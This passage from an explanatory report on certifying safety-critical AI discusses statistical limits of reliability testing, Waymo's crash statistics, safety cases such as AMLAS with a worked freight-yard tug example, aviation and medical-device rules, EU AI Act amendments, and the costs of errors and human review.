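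A developer's good record doesn't help much either. Littlewood and Strigini estimate that, if nothing else is known, the chance that the next product will succeed after *n* successes in *n* attempts is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes, the chance of failure is still one in twelve, even if the new product is similar to the old ones. Mathematical proof could in principle replace testing, but the National Academies say verification methods for neural networks are orders of magnitude behind the perception models now in use. A proof would also cover only a formal description of the world, which may leave out whatever causes the accident.

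Littlewood and Strigini calculate that, if nothing is known about a system except that it has run for a time *t*₀ without failing, it has only an even chance of running for *t*₀ again without failing. A system that has run for a thousand hours without failing therefore has a one in a million chance of surviving the next billion hours.

A system can be safe even if this is hard to show beforehand, and some complex software has turned out to be extremely reliable over years of use. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini wrote that their earlier message was still valid, but that they had never set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. Faster computers, for example, allow far more simulated testing, although assessors then have to trust the simulator and the program that checks its results. If nobody can show that a system meets its target, the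 options are to deploy it with limited confidence, not deploy it, or set a less strict target at first. Littlewood and Strigini regard setting a less strict target as a social and political decision about acceptable risk. They also reject the argument that because nobody can demonstrate 10⁻⁹, it must be right to certify systems without such a demonstration.

### Counting what assessors already know

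A Bayesian assessor starts with a probability for each possible failure rate, known as a prior, and revises it using the test results. Hardly anyone can justify a complete prior, and when a test produces no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on which prior the assessor chose. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial prior. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies it to driverless cars. The assessor states only a confidence, θ, that the car's failure rate is at or below the engineering goal, ε. Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the most pessimistic result.

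For a test without failures, the most pessimistic prior allows two possibilities: the car only just meets its goal, or it is only just worse than the required rate *p*. After *n* clean miles, the assessor's confidence that the car meets the required rate is then at least

θ·exp(−*n*ε) / [θ·exp(−*n*ε) + (1 − θ)·exp(−*np*)]

Suppose that the required rate is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, that the engineers aimed for a rate a hundred times lower, and that the regulator wants 95% confidence that the required rate is met. An assessor who was 90% confident before the test that the engineers had met their target needs 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure. An assessor who was 50% confident needs 273 million, so the method saves almost no testing. One who was 10% confident needs 476 million.

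The argument therefore depends on whether the 90% is justified. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could come from simple safety subsystems, such as one that stops the car, because engineers can verify these by conventional methods. A developer relying on its record alone would need eight similar products, all successful, to justify the 90% under Littlewood and Strigini's formula.

The method also requires many more miles than the ordinary calculation if someone dies during the test. Suppose there is one death, and the assessor allows that the best possible car might have a death rate as low as 10⁻¹⁵ per mile, an illustrative figure from Zhao and colleagues. The assessor who started at 90% now needs about 1.6 billion miles, compared with 435 million under the ordinary calculation. A car that good would almost never kill anyone, so the death is strong evidence that the tested car is not that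 good.

Salako and Muhammad (2026) found in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that conclusions from failure logs that lack detail can be dangerously optimistic, even when assessors try to use the logs cautiously. Their example is a monitor that either allows a car's planned manoeuvre or intervenes. It makes 50,000 decisions, with two false alarms and two misses. A log that recorded only "four failures" would not show how many hazards the monitor missed. Labelling the failures is also difficult. If the monitor brakes and nobody is hurt, analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking.

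### The largest record so far

Waymo has the largest operating record for driverless cars. By the end of June 2026, according to its safety data page, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Of these, 92 million were in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta. The counts below are calculated from the percentage and number of crashes avoided, both of which Waymo publishes.

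| Crashes involving | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| An airbag in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

The intervals in the table treat the human crash rate as exactly known. Waymo's method also accounts for uncertainty in that rate, but human drivers cover so many miles in these cities that this makes little difference. The interval for serious crashes is the widest because Waymo's cars had only three such crashes. Even the lower end of that interval is a large reduction, so chance can't plausibly explain the result.

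The comparison depends on the accuracy of the human benchmark. Waymo's researchers start with police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the counties where the cars operate. They keep only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways. Crowded districts have more crashes, so they weight each part of a county by how much Waymo drives there. They count crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because a crash between two human drivers involves two vehicles from the human population, while a Waymo crash usually involves only one Waymo. Police-reported crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average, so dividing human crashes by human miles would make Waymo's crash rate relative to humans look almost twice as high as it is.

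Many human crashes are never reported to the police. Waymo corrects for this when comparing injury crashes, using a national estimate that 32% of them go unreported, though the true figure may vary by city. Without the correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, rather than 82%. The other two benchmarks aren't corrected, which probably makes Waymo look slightly worse. Crashes in empty Waymos have fewer potential victims, which makes the injury figures look better, but airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and the reduction in airbag crashes is also 82%.

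A more serious limitation is that the benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers. British and United Nations rules call for a comparison with a careful driver, but Waymo says there are no good figures for how many miles sober, attentive people drive. If careful drivers in these cities crashed half as often as the average driver, as in the earlier invented example, Waymo's 82% reduction would shrink to 64%, which is still a clear advantage. Waymo's cars are also newer than most, with better brakes and sensors. An insurance study covering 25 million miles tried to allow for this by comparing them with recent models. It found 90% fewer injury claims, compared with 92% fewer when the comparison included all vehicles. Waymo worked on the study with the reinsurer Swiss Re and describes it as still under review.

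Peer-reviewed journals have published Waymo's method and its results up to 56.7 million miles, about a fifth of the current total. The results for the remaining miles are the company's own count, using the same method. Outsiders can check much of this count, because Waymo has to report crashes to the federal road safety regulator and offers the data for download. The count of serious crashes is less reliable because it depends on police reports, and Waymo classes a case as unknown when it hasn't obtained the report in time. Three additional serious crashes would lower the reduction from 95% to 90%.

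Independent opinion is mixed. In Waymo (2026), the company's June announcement, Carol Flannagan of the University of Michigan's transport research institute says that Waymo now drives enough miles for direct comparison with human crash rates, and that consistent results across cities strengthen the conclusions. Quartz, summarising Los Angeles Times reporting, cites analysts who object that the cars keep to mapped urban roads and that severe crashes are too few to support firm conclusions. Critics also want more evaluations by people who don't work with Waymo. The counts above are large enough to support firm conclusions about serious injuries taken together, but not about deaths or individual cities. The restriction to mapped roads casts less doubt on whether Waymo is safer than human drivers where it operates now than on whether it would be safer elsewhere.

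Small changes in the headline figure are weak evidence that the cars have become safer. Waymo (2026) announced 92% fewer serious crashes in March, then 94% in June, and the latest figure is 95%. The last increase came from about 50 million more miles without another serious crash. At Waymo's earlier rate of three serious crashes in 220 million miles, that would be likely even if the cars had not improved.

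### What the record doesn't settle

Waymo has now driven almost exactly the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but it does not yet publish a separate death rate because it considers the distance too short for a significant result. Its count of about three serious crashes includes any fatal ones. If none of the three was fatal, the zero-failure bound would put the upper limit on its fatal crash rate at 1.1 per 100 million miles, and if all three were, the limit would be 2.9. The national figure for 2024, 1.2, lies between these limits. The comparison is rough because the national figure counts deaths instead of vehicles in fatal crashes, and includes freeways.

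How soon this changes depends on how safe the cars are. If they were only 20% safer than human drivers, proving it would take more than 50 years at Waymo's current 4 million miles a week. If they cut deaths by 80%, they would have about a three in four chance of driving 435 million miles with no more than one death, which would be enough to show that their death rate is lower than that of human drivers.

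The same reasoning applies to individual cities. Waymo reports 100% fewer serious crashes than human drivers in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two over the same distance. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have a 15% chance of having none. Waymo also had none in Los Angeles, where human drivers would have had about ten, and this is strong evidence that its fleet is safer there. Neither result applies to snowy cities, because it hardly ever snows where Waymo now operates. The company also leaves freeways out of its comparison because it has driven too few miles on them.

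An average can also hide a serious weakness in a rare situation. Federal agencies opened investigations into Waymo cars that drove past stopped school buses, which drivers must not do while children are getting on or off. Usually no child is in the way, so these violations rarely cause a crash that would count in the crash rate. Suppose one mile in 10,000 involves a situation like this, and Waymo's cars are ten times as likely as human drivers to injure someone in it. Over 271 million miles, that would produce about one of the 183 injury crashes. That is too few to reveal the problem in the total, but investigators can find it by examining how the cars behave, without waiting for an injury.

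In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California. A collision like this is at most one of the seven pedestrian-injury crashes Waymo reports, compared with 93 expected from human drivers. Even a very good driver will sometimes hit someone, so the collision doesn't undermine that comparison. But the comparison doesn't show whether a careful driver would have gone more slowly outside a school, because the figures don't separate children from adults or school streets from others, and they include every crash regardless of fault.

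Waymo's reduction in injury crashes varies widely by type of crash. Its cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. The 88 rear-end crashes make up almost half of Waymo's total. The breakdown doesn't separate crashes in which a Waymo hit the vehicle ahead from those in which another driver hit the Waymo, and these would need quite different remedies.

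### When the software changes

Waymo adds up miles from all its software versions, so its record doesn't show how safe the current version is on its own. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) gives the strict rule that tests support a claim about reliability only if engineers ran them on the same version of the software. At 4 million miles a week, a new version needs about three and a half weeks without a serious crash to show that its rate of such crashes is lower than human drivers'. It needs about 16 months without a death to meet Kalra and Paddock's bound. If Waymo updates its software more often than that, no version will be in use long enough to meet the bound.

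Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no limit to how much harm a bad repair can do. Even a small repair can therefore weaken the earlier evidence that a system is safe, though discarding all of that evidence each time seems excessive, since most repairs make a system better. Suppose a car causes one death per 100 million miles, and an update has a 99.9% chance of leaving this rate unchanged and a 0.1% chance of making it 1,000 times worse. The expected death rate then doubles, although the update is almost certainly harmless. After recalling its cars over the danger of flooded roads, Waymo has to change the software to remove that danger, but the change weakens the evidence that everything else still works.

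Assessors can still use some of the evidence from an earlier version if they can justify a belief about how it compares with the new one. Zhao and colleagues extended their method to do this for new versions and for moves to new environments. Salako and Muhammad describe later work by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, which uses a car's earlier safe miles as evidence for the changed car, assuming the change was an improvement. That assumption needs its own evidence, such as simulations or tests of the old and new software on the same recorded situations.

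Releasing an update gradually also limits the damage. In the example above, the bad version would kill someone every 100,000 miles, so 300,000 miles without a death would rule out a death rate that high with 95% confidence. Waymo's whole fleet drives that far in about half a day, and a small part of the fleet could do it in a few weeks while exposing fewer people to the risk. Bishop and colleagues, whose work Salako and Muhammad also describe, propose this kind of staged deployment, in which the fleet grows as evidence of safety accumulates. It catches large mistakes quickly, but a 20% increase in the death rate would still take billions of miles to detect.

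Waymo decides whether a new version is ready by testing it against the company's own acceptance criteria and setting out the reasoning in a safety case. It uses its crash record only later, to check whether that process worked.

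## What certifiers ask for when a rate cannot be shown

Aviation regulators ask manufacturers to show how they developed flight-control software, because nobody could run it for long enough to measure its failure rate. DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, lists 71 objectives for the most critical programs, such as tracing code back to written requirements. In this approach, which engineers call assurance, evidence of how a team specified, built, tested, limited and monitored a system replaces a measured failure rate.

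Learned components don't fit these standards. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (*Aerospace*, 2026) attributes the problem to the shift from requirements to data. Nobody can trace a parameter in a neural network to a requirement, because no engineer wrote it to meet one.

The main safety standard for cars, ISO 26262, has a similar gap because it covers only parts that malfunction. A newer standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise even when everything works as designed, as in Tempe, where Uber's system reported no failure. It requires developers to address known dangerous situations and search for unknown ones.

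### A safety case for a pedestrian detector

Developers assemble this evidence into a safety case, the structured argument that the UN rules require. Researchers at the University of York developed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method for the machine learning part of the case. Under this method, developers first set the scope, then justify the safety requirements, the data, the training, the tests on unseen data and the integration into the whole system, in that order.

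Suppose a company wants to run a driverless tug (a small tractor that pulls carts) around its freight yard. A camera and a neural network detect people, and ordinary software applies the brakes. About ten times a year someone in the tug's path fails to move away, and the company will tolerate one collision in 100 years. Its main claim is therefore that the tug will hit at most one in 1,000 of these people. The company limits the claim to adults standing or walking in this yard, in dry daylight, with the tug moving at up to 5 metres a second.

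Engineers then turn the claim about the tug into a requirement for the network. The tug travels 2.5 metres in the half-second it needs to process an image and apply the brakes, and another 3.1 metres while braking at 4 metres per second squared. The network must therefore flag a person before the tug comes within about 6 metres. If the brakes never fail, the network may miss up to one approach in 1,000.

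The requirement is set per approach rather than per image because a network that misses a person in one image is more likely to miss them in the next. At ten images a second, a person who becomes visible at 15 metres appears in about 18 images before the tug reaches the 6-metre mark. A network that classifies 97% of images correctly could still miss a particular person in all 18.

The argument divides the main claim into smaller ones, and the company records the evidence for each along with any reason to doubt it.

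| Supporting claim | Evidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The requirement is right | Hazard analysis, braking calculation | People sometimes kneel to fix a cart |
| The data represent the yard | Counts of images by light, clothing and distance | All the images date from summer |
| The training suited the task | Training records, comparison of candidate models | The scoring may have favoured few false alarms over few misses |
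| The network meets the requirement | 3,000 filmed approaches, no misses | Only 12 volunteers took part |
| The whole tug stops in time | Track tests with dummies | Worn tyres lengthen the stopping distance |
| The conditions stay the same | Rain sensor, monthly review of near misses | Staff may not report near misses |

The 3,000 filmed approaches would be just enough to support the claim under the zero-failure bound if they were independent trials, but the same 12 volunteers made all of them. Suppose the network never recognises one person in 50, perhaps because of how they dress. The true miss rate would then be 2%, twenty times the limit, but there is a 78% chance that none of the 12 volunteers is such a person, so the test would probably find no misses. The company would need about 150 different volunteers to rule this out with 95% confidence.

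It could also narrow the claim by requiring everyone in the yard to wear the same bright jacket, or rely less on the network by limiting the tug to 1 metre a second and fitting a laser scanner that halts it for any object within a metre. The tug stops in about 0.6 metres at that speed, so the scanner would protect people whether or not the network recognised them. Engineers know how to verify a laser scanner, though the tug would be slow.

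Real safety cases are much longer. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) applied AMLAS to a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs only in a simulator. They chose a minimal operational domain, but the method still required 34 pieces of documented evidence. They tested both whether the network recognised pedestrians and whether the car braked, because tests of the model alone miss many safety violations.

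Borg and colleagues believe their evidence is sufficient, but they warn that simulated data are a particularly weak source of negative examples, meaning scenes without a pedestrian, which makes false alarms on real roads hard to predict. They also found that the formula for choosing between candidate models determines important trade-offs, so the whole team has to agree on it.

### Guidance that is not yet a standard

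Companies have few international standards to follow for AI in safety functions. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), or TR 5469, is a technical report, which offers guidance and sets no requirements. It covers AI that performs a safety function, like the gas detector in the earlier example; conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, like the laser scanner on the tug; and AI that helps engineers design safety functions.

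The report classifies AI technologies by how far existing safety standards can apply to them, and separately by how much the AI's output affects the system. Where developers can't show compliance with existing standards directly, it recommends setting acceptance criteria for each of three stages in building and running the AI. The reasons it gives for why AI is hard to verify include the lack of a written specification, limited test coverage, and conditions that change over time. A model that keeps learning in service is even harder to verify because its behaviour gradually moves away from what engineers tested.

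ISO and IEC are preparing a successor, TS 22440, a technical specification that can set requirements but ranks below a full international standard. Voting on a committee draft of Part 3, which gives examples of how to apply the specification, closed on 11 April 2026.

### Europe's proposed rules for aircraft

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has gone further and proposed rules. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) distinguishes four levels of AI:

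- Level 0 gathers and analyses information without any link to a decision.
- Level 1 assists a person who decides.
- Level 2 makes decisions or acts automatically under human oversight.
- Level 3 operates with little or no human intervention in real time.

A cockpit system described by AVweb, which helps crews compare options while the pilot decides, would fit Level 1.

EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI in aviation in November 2025. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), it covers Levels 1 and 2, and a second proposal planned for 2026 would adapt the general framework to particular areas of aviation. The comment period for the first proposal closed in March 2026, and AVweb reported in September that EASA had not yet published its responses.

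Guidance for Level 3 is at an earlier stage. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft concept paper that extends its guidance to this level, including operations with no human user present. The paper also covers reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. The comment period closed on 12 August.

EASA can consider individual products before the general rules are ready. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reports that the agency's AI programme manager, Guillaume Soudain, thought an AI system for detecting air traffic might be certified in early 2026, with continuous safety assessment once in service.

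EASA wants evidence that a system performs its function safely within a declared operational domain, including evidence about how the developer selected and labelled the data. It suggests that regulators ask applicants what the system should not be used for, whether tests covered abnormal conditions and rare extremes, and how the operator will notice if performance gets worse.

The evidence required also depends on how much people rely on the output. Suppose an airline uses AI to draft maintenance schedules. The tool may not need approval if engineers independently verify everything in the schedules, but it does if they rely on them without that check. Checking can therefore replace assurance, provided engineers catch the errors. EASA warns that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

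### Approving changes before they happen

Assurance evidence, like a driving record, can go out of date when the software changes. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires a new submission for any change to a medical device that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, the law has allowed the FDA to approve planned changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan.

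In its guidance on predetermined change control plans for AI, finalised in December 2024, the FDA asks the manufacturer to describe the intended changes, set out how it will develop, test and release them, and assess their benefits and risks. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan. A change outside the plan goes through the normal process.

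The maker of the screening system from the earlier example might plan to retrain it each year on images from new scanners. It could commit to releasing a new version only if that version still detects at least 90% of real cases and correctly clears at least 95% of healthy people. This protects patients better than a general promise to test carefully, because the maker sets the pass mark before seeing the results.

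But a plan also has to limit how many versions the maker can test. Suppose retraining lowers the true detection rate to 88%, and the test contains 500 real cases. The new version has roughly a 10% chance of scoring 90% or more by luck. If the maker trains ten such versions and tests each on fresh cases, there is about a 60% chance that at least one will pass. Reusing the same cases is also a problem, because developers can gradually tune the system to them.

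### The EU AI Act after the 2026 amendment

The European Union's AI Act makes assurance a legal duty for AI systems it classifies as high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives robot-assisted surgery and safety components in transport as examples. Makers must manage risks, control data quality, keep documentation and logs, provide for human oversight, and achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy. The Act doesn't set a maximum error rate.

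These duties were to begin in August 2026 for some uses and August 2027 for others. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them and took machinery out of their direct scope. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* says the duties themselves have not changed.

| Where the AI performs a safety function | When the high-risk duties apply |
|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure, such as electricity supply | From 2 December 2027 |
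| Products such as medical devices, lifts and toys | From 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery | Not directly; similar rules must apply under the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028 |
| Aircraft and road vehicles | Not directly; regulators must take the requirements into account in each sector's own rules |

The EU delayed its rules for high-risk AI mainly because the technical standards weren't ready. A company that follows an officially recognised standard can presume it complies with the AI Act, but without one it has to guess what "appropriate" accuracy means. TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027* quotes Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen denying that the EU was backing down from the rules. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new dates are fixed regardless of when the standards appear, so companies could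 face the same problem again.

The argument for moving machinery to its own regulation was that two sets of rules would overlap. Caroli (2026) explains in *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act* that the European Parliament wanted to exempt all the regulated products, because existing laws already covered them heavily and a second layer would add cost. The final text moves only machinery. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), the Machinery Regulation becomes the main framework for AI that performs a safety function in a machine.

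The European Trade Union Confederation objects to this in Social Europe. It gives the example of a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a worker, so the emergency brake never engages, and no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the AI was at fault. The Confederation argues that the Act could already prevent duplication, and that nobody yet knows how fully the Act's safeguards will reappear in the Machinery Regulation. Manufacturers may use the standards written for the Act until the regulation has its own AI standards, but the Confederation says standards can't create protections missing from the law.

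The move does not have to delay protection, because the postponed duties would not have covered machinery before August 2028. But while the duties for lifts will start automatically then, the Commission must first write the new requirements for machinery, and Parliament or the member states' governments can block them. The amendment requires protection "consistent with" the Act, which should include the logs missing from the forklift example. The unions are right to ask for a timetable, because forklift drivers depend on the Commission finishing on time.

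They also fear a narrower definition of "safety component". The amended definition covers parts intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and parts whose failure endangers people or property. An emergency brake clearly qualifies. It is less clear whether a pedestrian display sold purely as driver assistance does, because the amendment's preamble excludes user assistance from safety functions, but the display's failure might still endanger someone.

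Another provision could discourage improvements. If a manufacturer lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the duties begin, it can keep selling that model without meeting them, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A manufacturer with a mediocre detector might avoid a significant redesign that would save lives, because it would trigger the full set of duties. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

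### Whether good process shows safety

Critics object that a team can follow every step of a method and still build a dangerous machine. Waymo's cars drove into floodwater even though the company sets out its reasoning in safety cases. The objection is weaker against track tests showing that the tug stops than against training records, which show only that its developers were careful. Track tests cover only the situations that somebody thought of, so certifiers also ask how the developers searched for others. Borg and colleagues cite earlier researchers who consider it an open question when a safety case has dealt with a concern sufficiently.

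Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. She recommended that engineers instead try to show that the system is unsafe.

In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The Nimrod's recent safety case had missed the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, found in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. He still recommended keeping safety cases, but wanted to make them shorter and easier to understand, and to rename them "risk cases".

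*Assurance 2.0* (Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, 2020) requires authors to search for "defeaters", reasons the argument might be wrong, and to record how they dealt with each one. The tug's table lists doubts of this kind. UL 4600, an American standard for the safety cases of driverless vehicles, calls for independent assessment. Both measures make bad news harder to ignore, but authors can still list only the doubts they know how to answer, and an assessor may depend on the developer for information and future work.

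Overconfidence in the safety case matters even when road tests follow. In the earlier example of Zhao and colleagues' method, an assessor who started out 90% confident could be 95% confident that the car meets the required rate after 69 million miles without a death. If the safety case justified only 50% confidence at the start, the same miles would guarantee only 68%.

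## Counting the cost of errors, false alarms and checking

Tests and safety cases can establish how often a system makes mistakes, but two systems that make the same number of mistakes can do very different amounts of harm. In the earlier screening example, the AI misses 50 of 500 sick people and raises 4,975 false alarms. A missed patient may die early, while most people with a false alarm lose a day or two to further tests and worry. Anyone choosing between this system and another has to decide how many false alarms are as bad as one miss.

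### Expected cost

The expected cost of a system is the number of errors of each kind it is likely to make, multiplied by the cost of one such error:

expected cost = misses × C_miss + false alarms × C_FA

C_miss is the extra harm done by passing a sick person instead of flagging them, and C_FA is the extra harm done by flagging a healthy person instead of passing them. Both include suffering as well as bills, so somebody has to express suffering and bills in the same unit, usually money.

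Suppose a miss costs $100,000 and a false alarm costs $500. Suppose also that doctors reading the same 100,000 scans without AI detect the disease in 85% of the people who have it and clear 97% of those who don't.

| Invented example | Misses | False alarms | Cost of misses | Cost of false alarms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 50 | 4,975 | $5.00m | $2.49m | $7.49m |
| People | 75 | 2,985 | $7.50m | $1.49m | $8.99m |

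The AI is $1.5 million cheaper, although the doctors are more accurate, at 96.9% against 95.0%.

The doctors also score higher than the AI on F1, a popular measure in machine learning, by 0.22 to 0.15. F1 combines the share of real cases caught with the share of flags that are right. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, assessed 32 measures against two requirements. A measure should not reward a model for giving wrong probabilities, and it should either be purely statistical or properly account for the consequences of errors. F1 was the only measure that failed both.

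### The probability at which to flag a case

Many systems give each case a probability, and somebody chooses the threshold above which the system raises a flag. The two costs determine where that threshold should be. If a particular person has the disease with probability *q*, passing them has an expected cost of *q* × C_miss, and flagging them has an expected cost of (1 − *q*) × C_FA. Flagging is the cheaper choice when

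(1 − *q*) × C_FA < *q* × C_miss

which rearranges to

*q* > C_FA / (C_FA + C_miss)

With the invented costs, the threshold is 500/100,500, or about 0.5%, so the hospital should call back even someone who is 99% likely to be healthy. The same rule applies to the gas detector. If a needless shutdown costs $200,000 and an explosion costs $50 million, the plant should shut down whenever the probability of a leak exceeds 0.4%, even though at that probability there would be about 250 needless shutdowns for each necessary one.

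The harm from missing a hazard depends on how much anyone could have done about it. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, give the example of a drug that lowers a patient's risk of a heart attack by a tenth but gives one patient in 100 an equally serious side effect. The drug is worth taking only if the patient's risk is above 10%, because at 10% it prevents one heart attack per 100 patients, which only offsets the side effect. If the drug were twice as effective, the threshold would fall to 5%. A hospital may therefore need to change an alarm's threshold when a treatment improves, even if the disease and the software have not changed.

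Experts who agree about a model can still disagree about the threshold for acting on it. ADNEX, a model discussed by Van Calster and colleagues, estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, which helps surgeons choose between a conservative operation and a more extensive one. A common threshold is 10%, at which surgeons accept up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each necessary one. When the researchers consulted clinicians in several countries, the suggested thresholds ranged from 5% to 40%. Surgeons accept up to 19 unnecessary operations for each necessary one at 5%, and up to one and a half at 40%. The clinicians therefore differed by a factor of almost 13 in how bad they thought a miss was relative to a false alarm.

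The rule also works only if the probabilities are right. Researchers often summarise a model by its area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that it gives a randomly chosen sick person a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. ADNEX scored 0.91 in one test on 894 women. But Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing all of ADNEX's probabilities by 100 would leave its AUC unchanged, while putting even women who almost certainly had cancer below the threshold for extensive surgery.

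Van Calster and colleagues reject the simpler rule that some hospitals may prefer, such as detecting at least 90% of cancers, because the threshold needed to reach 90% varies with prevalence and with the false alarm rate. One hospital following the rule could end up treating a miss as ten times worse than a false alarm, and another as a hundred times worse, without either having decided to.

### Net benefit

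Net benefit uses the same reasoning but counts in true detections instead of dollars. It subtracts the false alarms from the true detections, after weighting each false alarm by its cost relative to a miss:

net benefit = (true detections − false alarms × C_FA / C_miss) / number of cases

In the example, 200 false alarms are as bad as one miss. The AI's 4,975 false alarms therefore cancel out about 25 of its 450 detections, which leaves 425. The doctors' 2,985 false alarms cancel out about 15 of their 425 detections, which leaves 410. The difference of 15 detections is worth $1.5 million at $100,000 each, as before.

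Calculating net benefit requires only a judgment of how bad one type of error is relative to the other. A doctor can judge that missing an aggressive prostate cancer is nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy without putting a price on either. Vickers and colleagues recommend calculating net benefit across the range of ratios a reasonable person might hold, and comparing the model with intervening on everyone and on no one. The results for the screening example are as follows.

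| How many times worse a miss is than a false alarm | Best option |
|---|---|
| Less than 7 | Screen no one |
| 7 to 80 | Doctors |
| 80 to 1,890 | AI |
| More than 1,890 | Follow-up tests for everyone |

The hospital doesn't have to agree on an exact figure, because the AI is the best of the four options for anyone who considers a miss between 100 and 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. But if follow-up meant a $1,500 biopsy instead of $500 of scans, the ratio would be 67 and the doctors would be the better choice.

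Using a test can also be worse than not using it. In an example from Vickers and colleagues, 10% of men with a suspicious blood result have aggressive prostate cancer. A second test detects 40% of those cancers and correctly clears 90% of the men without it. If a miss is nine times as bad as a needless biopsy, using the second test has a net benefit equivalent to 3 detections per 100 men, while a biopsy for everyone has a net benefit of zero. If a miss is 19 times as bad, the net benefit is 3.5 with the test and 5.3 with a biopsy for everyone, so a man who is very worried about cancer would do better to have the biopsy without the second test.

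Prevalence changes the ranking too. If 0.1% of the people screened had the disease, the AI would cost $3.5 million and the doctors $3.0 million, because the AI would have few cases to catch but about as many healthy people to flag by mistake. At the specialist clinic, where prevalence is 10%, the AI would cost $102 million per 100,000 patients and the doctors $151 million, but follow-up tests for everyone would cost $45 million. More than 1% of the patients the AI clears there would be ill, twice the probability at which the hospital should flag someone. The clinic should lower the AI's threshold or test everyone instead, even though the AI's detection and false alarm rates are no worse there than in general screening.

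This assumes that the clinic can carry out all those tests. If it can't, each needless test delays someone who is ill, so a false alarm costs more than $500. The formula treats the cost of each error as fixed, which is reasonable for a few thousand false alarms spread over a year but not for more than the staff can handle.

### What checking has to achieve

Suppose the hospital group pays doctors $20 for each AI output they check. Checking all 100,000 costs $2 million, as much as 20 misses. The AI makes 50 misses, so the checks save money only if the doctors catch more than 40% of them, ignoring any false alarms they remove. Vickers and colleagues treat the burden of a test in the same way. They convert it into lost detections and subtract those from net benefit.

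If the doctors also cancelled half of the false alarms, they would save $1.24 million, so they would need to catch only 15% of the misses. But a doctor who can overrule a flag can also dismiss a real case, and one such mistake costs as much as cancelling 200 false alarms saves.

Checking an AI becomes harder to justify as the AI improves. If the AI detected 90% of cases and missed 50, a perfect reviewer would cost $40,000 per miss caught. If it detected 99%, it would miss only five, and the same checks would cost $400,000 per miss caught. At these prices the hospital should stop checking every case, even though five people would still go home with an undetected disease.

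Doctors could instead check only the doubtful cases. Suppose the AI gives a confidence score with each output, and 30 of its 50 misses are among the least confident tenth of the people it passes. Checking that tenth costs $189,000, which pays off if the doctors catch at least two of the 30. The saving depends on whether the AI's confidence is lower when it is wrong, and often it isn't.

Running the software can be very cheap compared with human checks. *Autonomous intelligence for mining productivity* (Guerin, Dehoux and Nakhla, 2026) describes a prototype that uses several language models to answer questions from dispatchers at a mine. Four sample queries cost $0.28 to $0.42 each, with a median of $0.36. At that price 100,000 queries would cost $36,000, less than a fiftieth of the cost of having people check as many outputs at $20 each. The four queries were reviews of production and equipment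 rather than emergency decisions, and the researchers have not yet run a controlled evaluation, so the figures don't show whether the answers were right. The researchers argue that the cost of a decision should include human oversight and lost opportunities as well as computing.

### How much of the output people have to check

The review burden is the share of outputs a person must check to keep the remaining errors below a set limit. *The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) measured it for six financial paperwork tasks, such as extracting fees from fund documents and checking whether accounts reconcile. Four language models did each task in three ways, for 72 combinations in total. In the first, the model only did the task. In the second, it also had to cite its sources, state its confidence and decline to answer when the document didn't support an answer. In the third, it did all this and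 then checked its own work.

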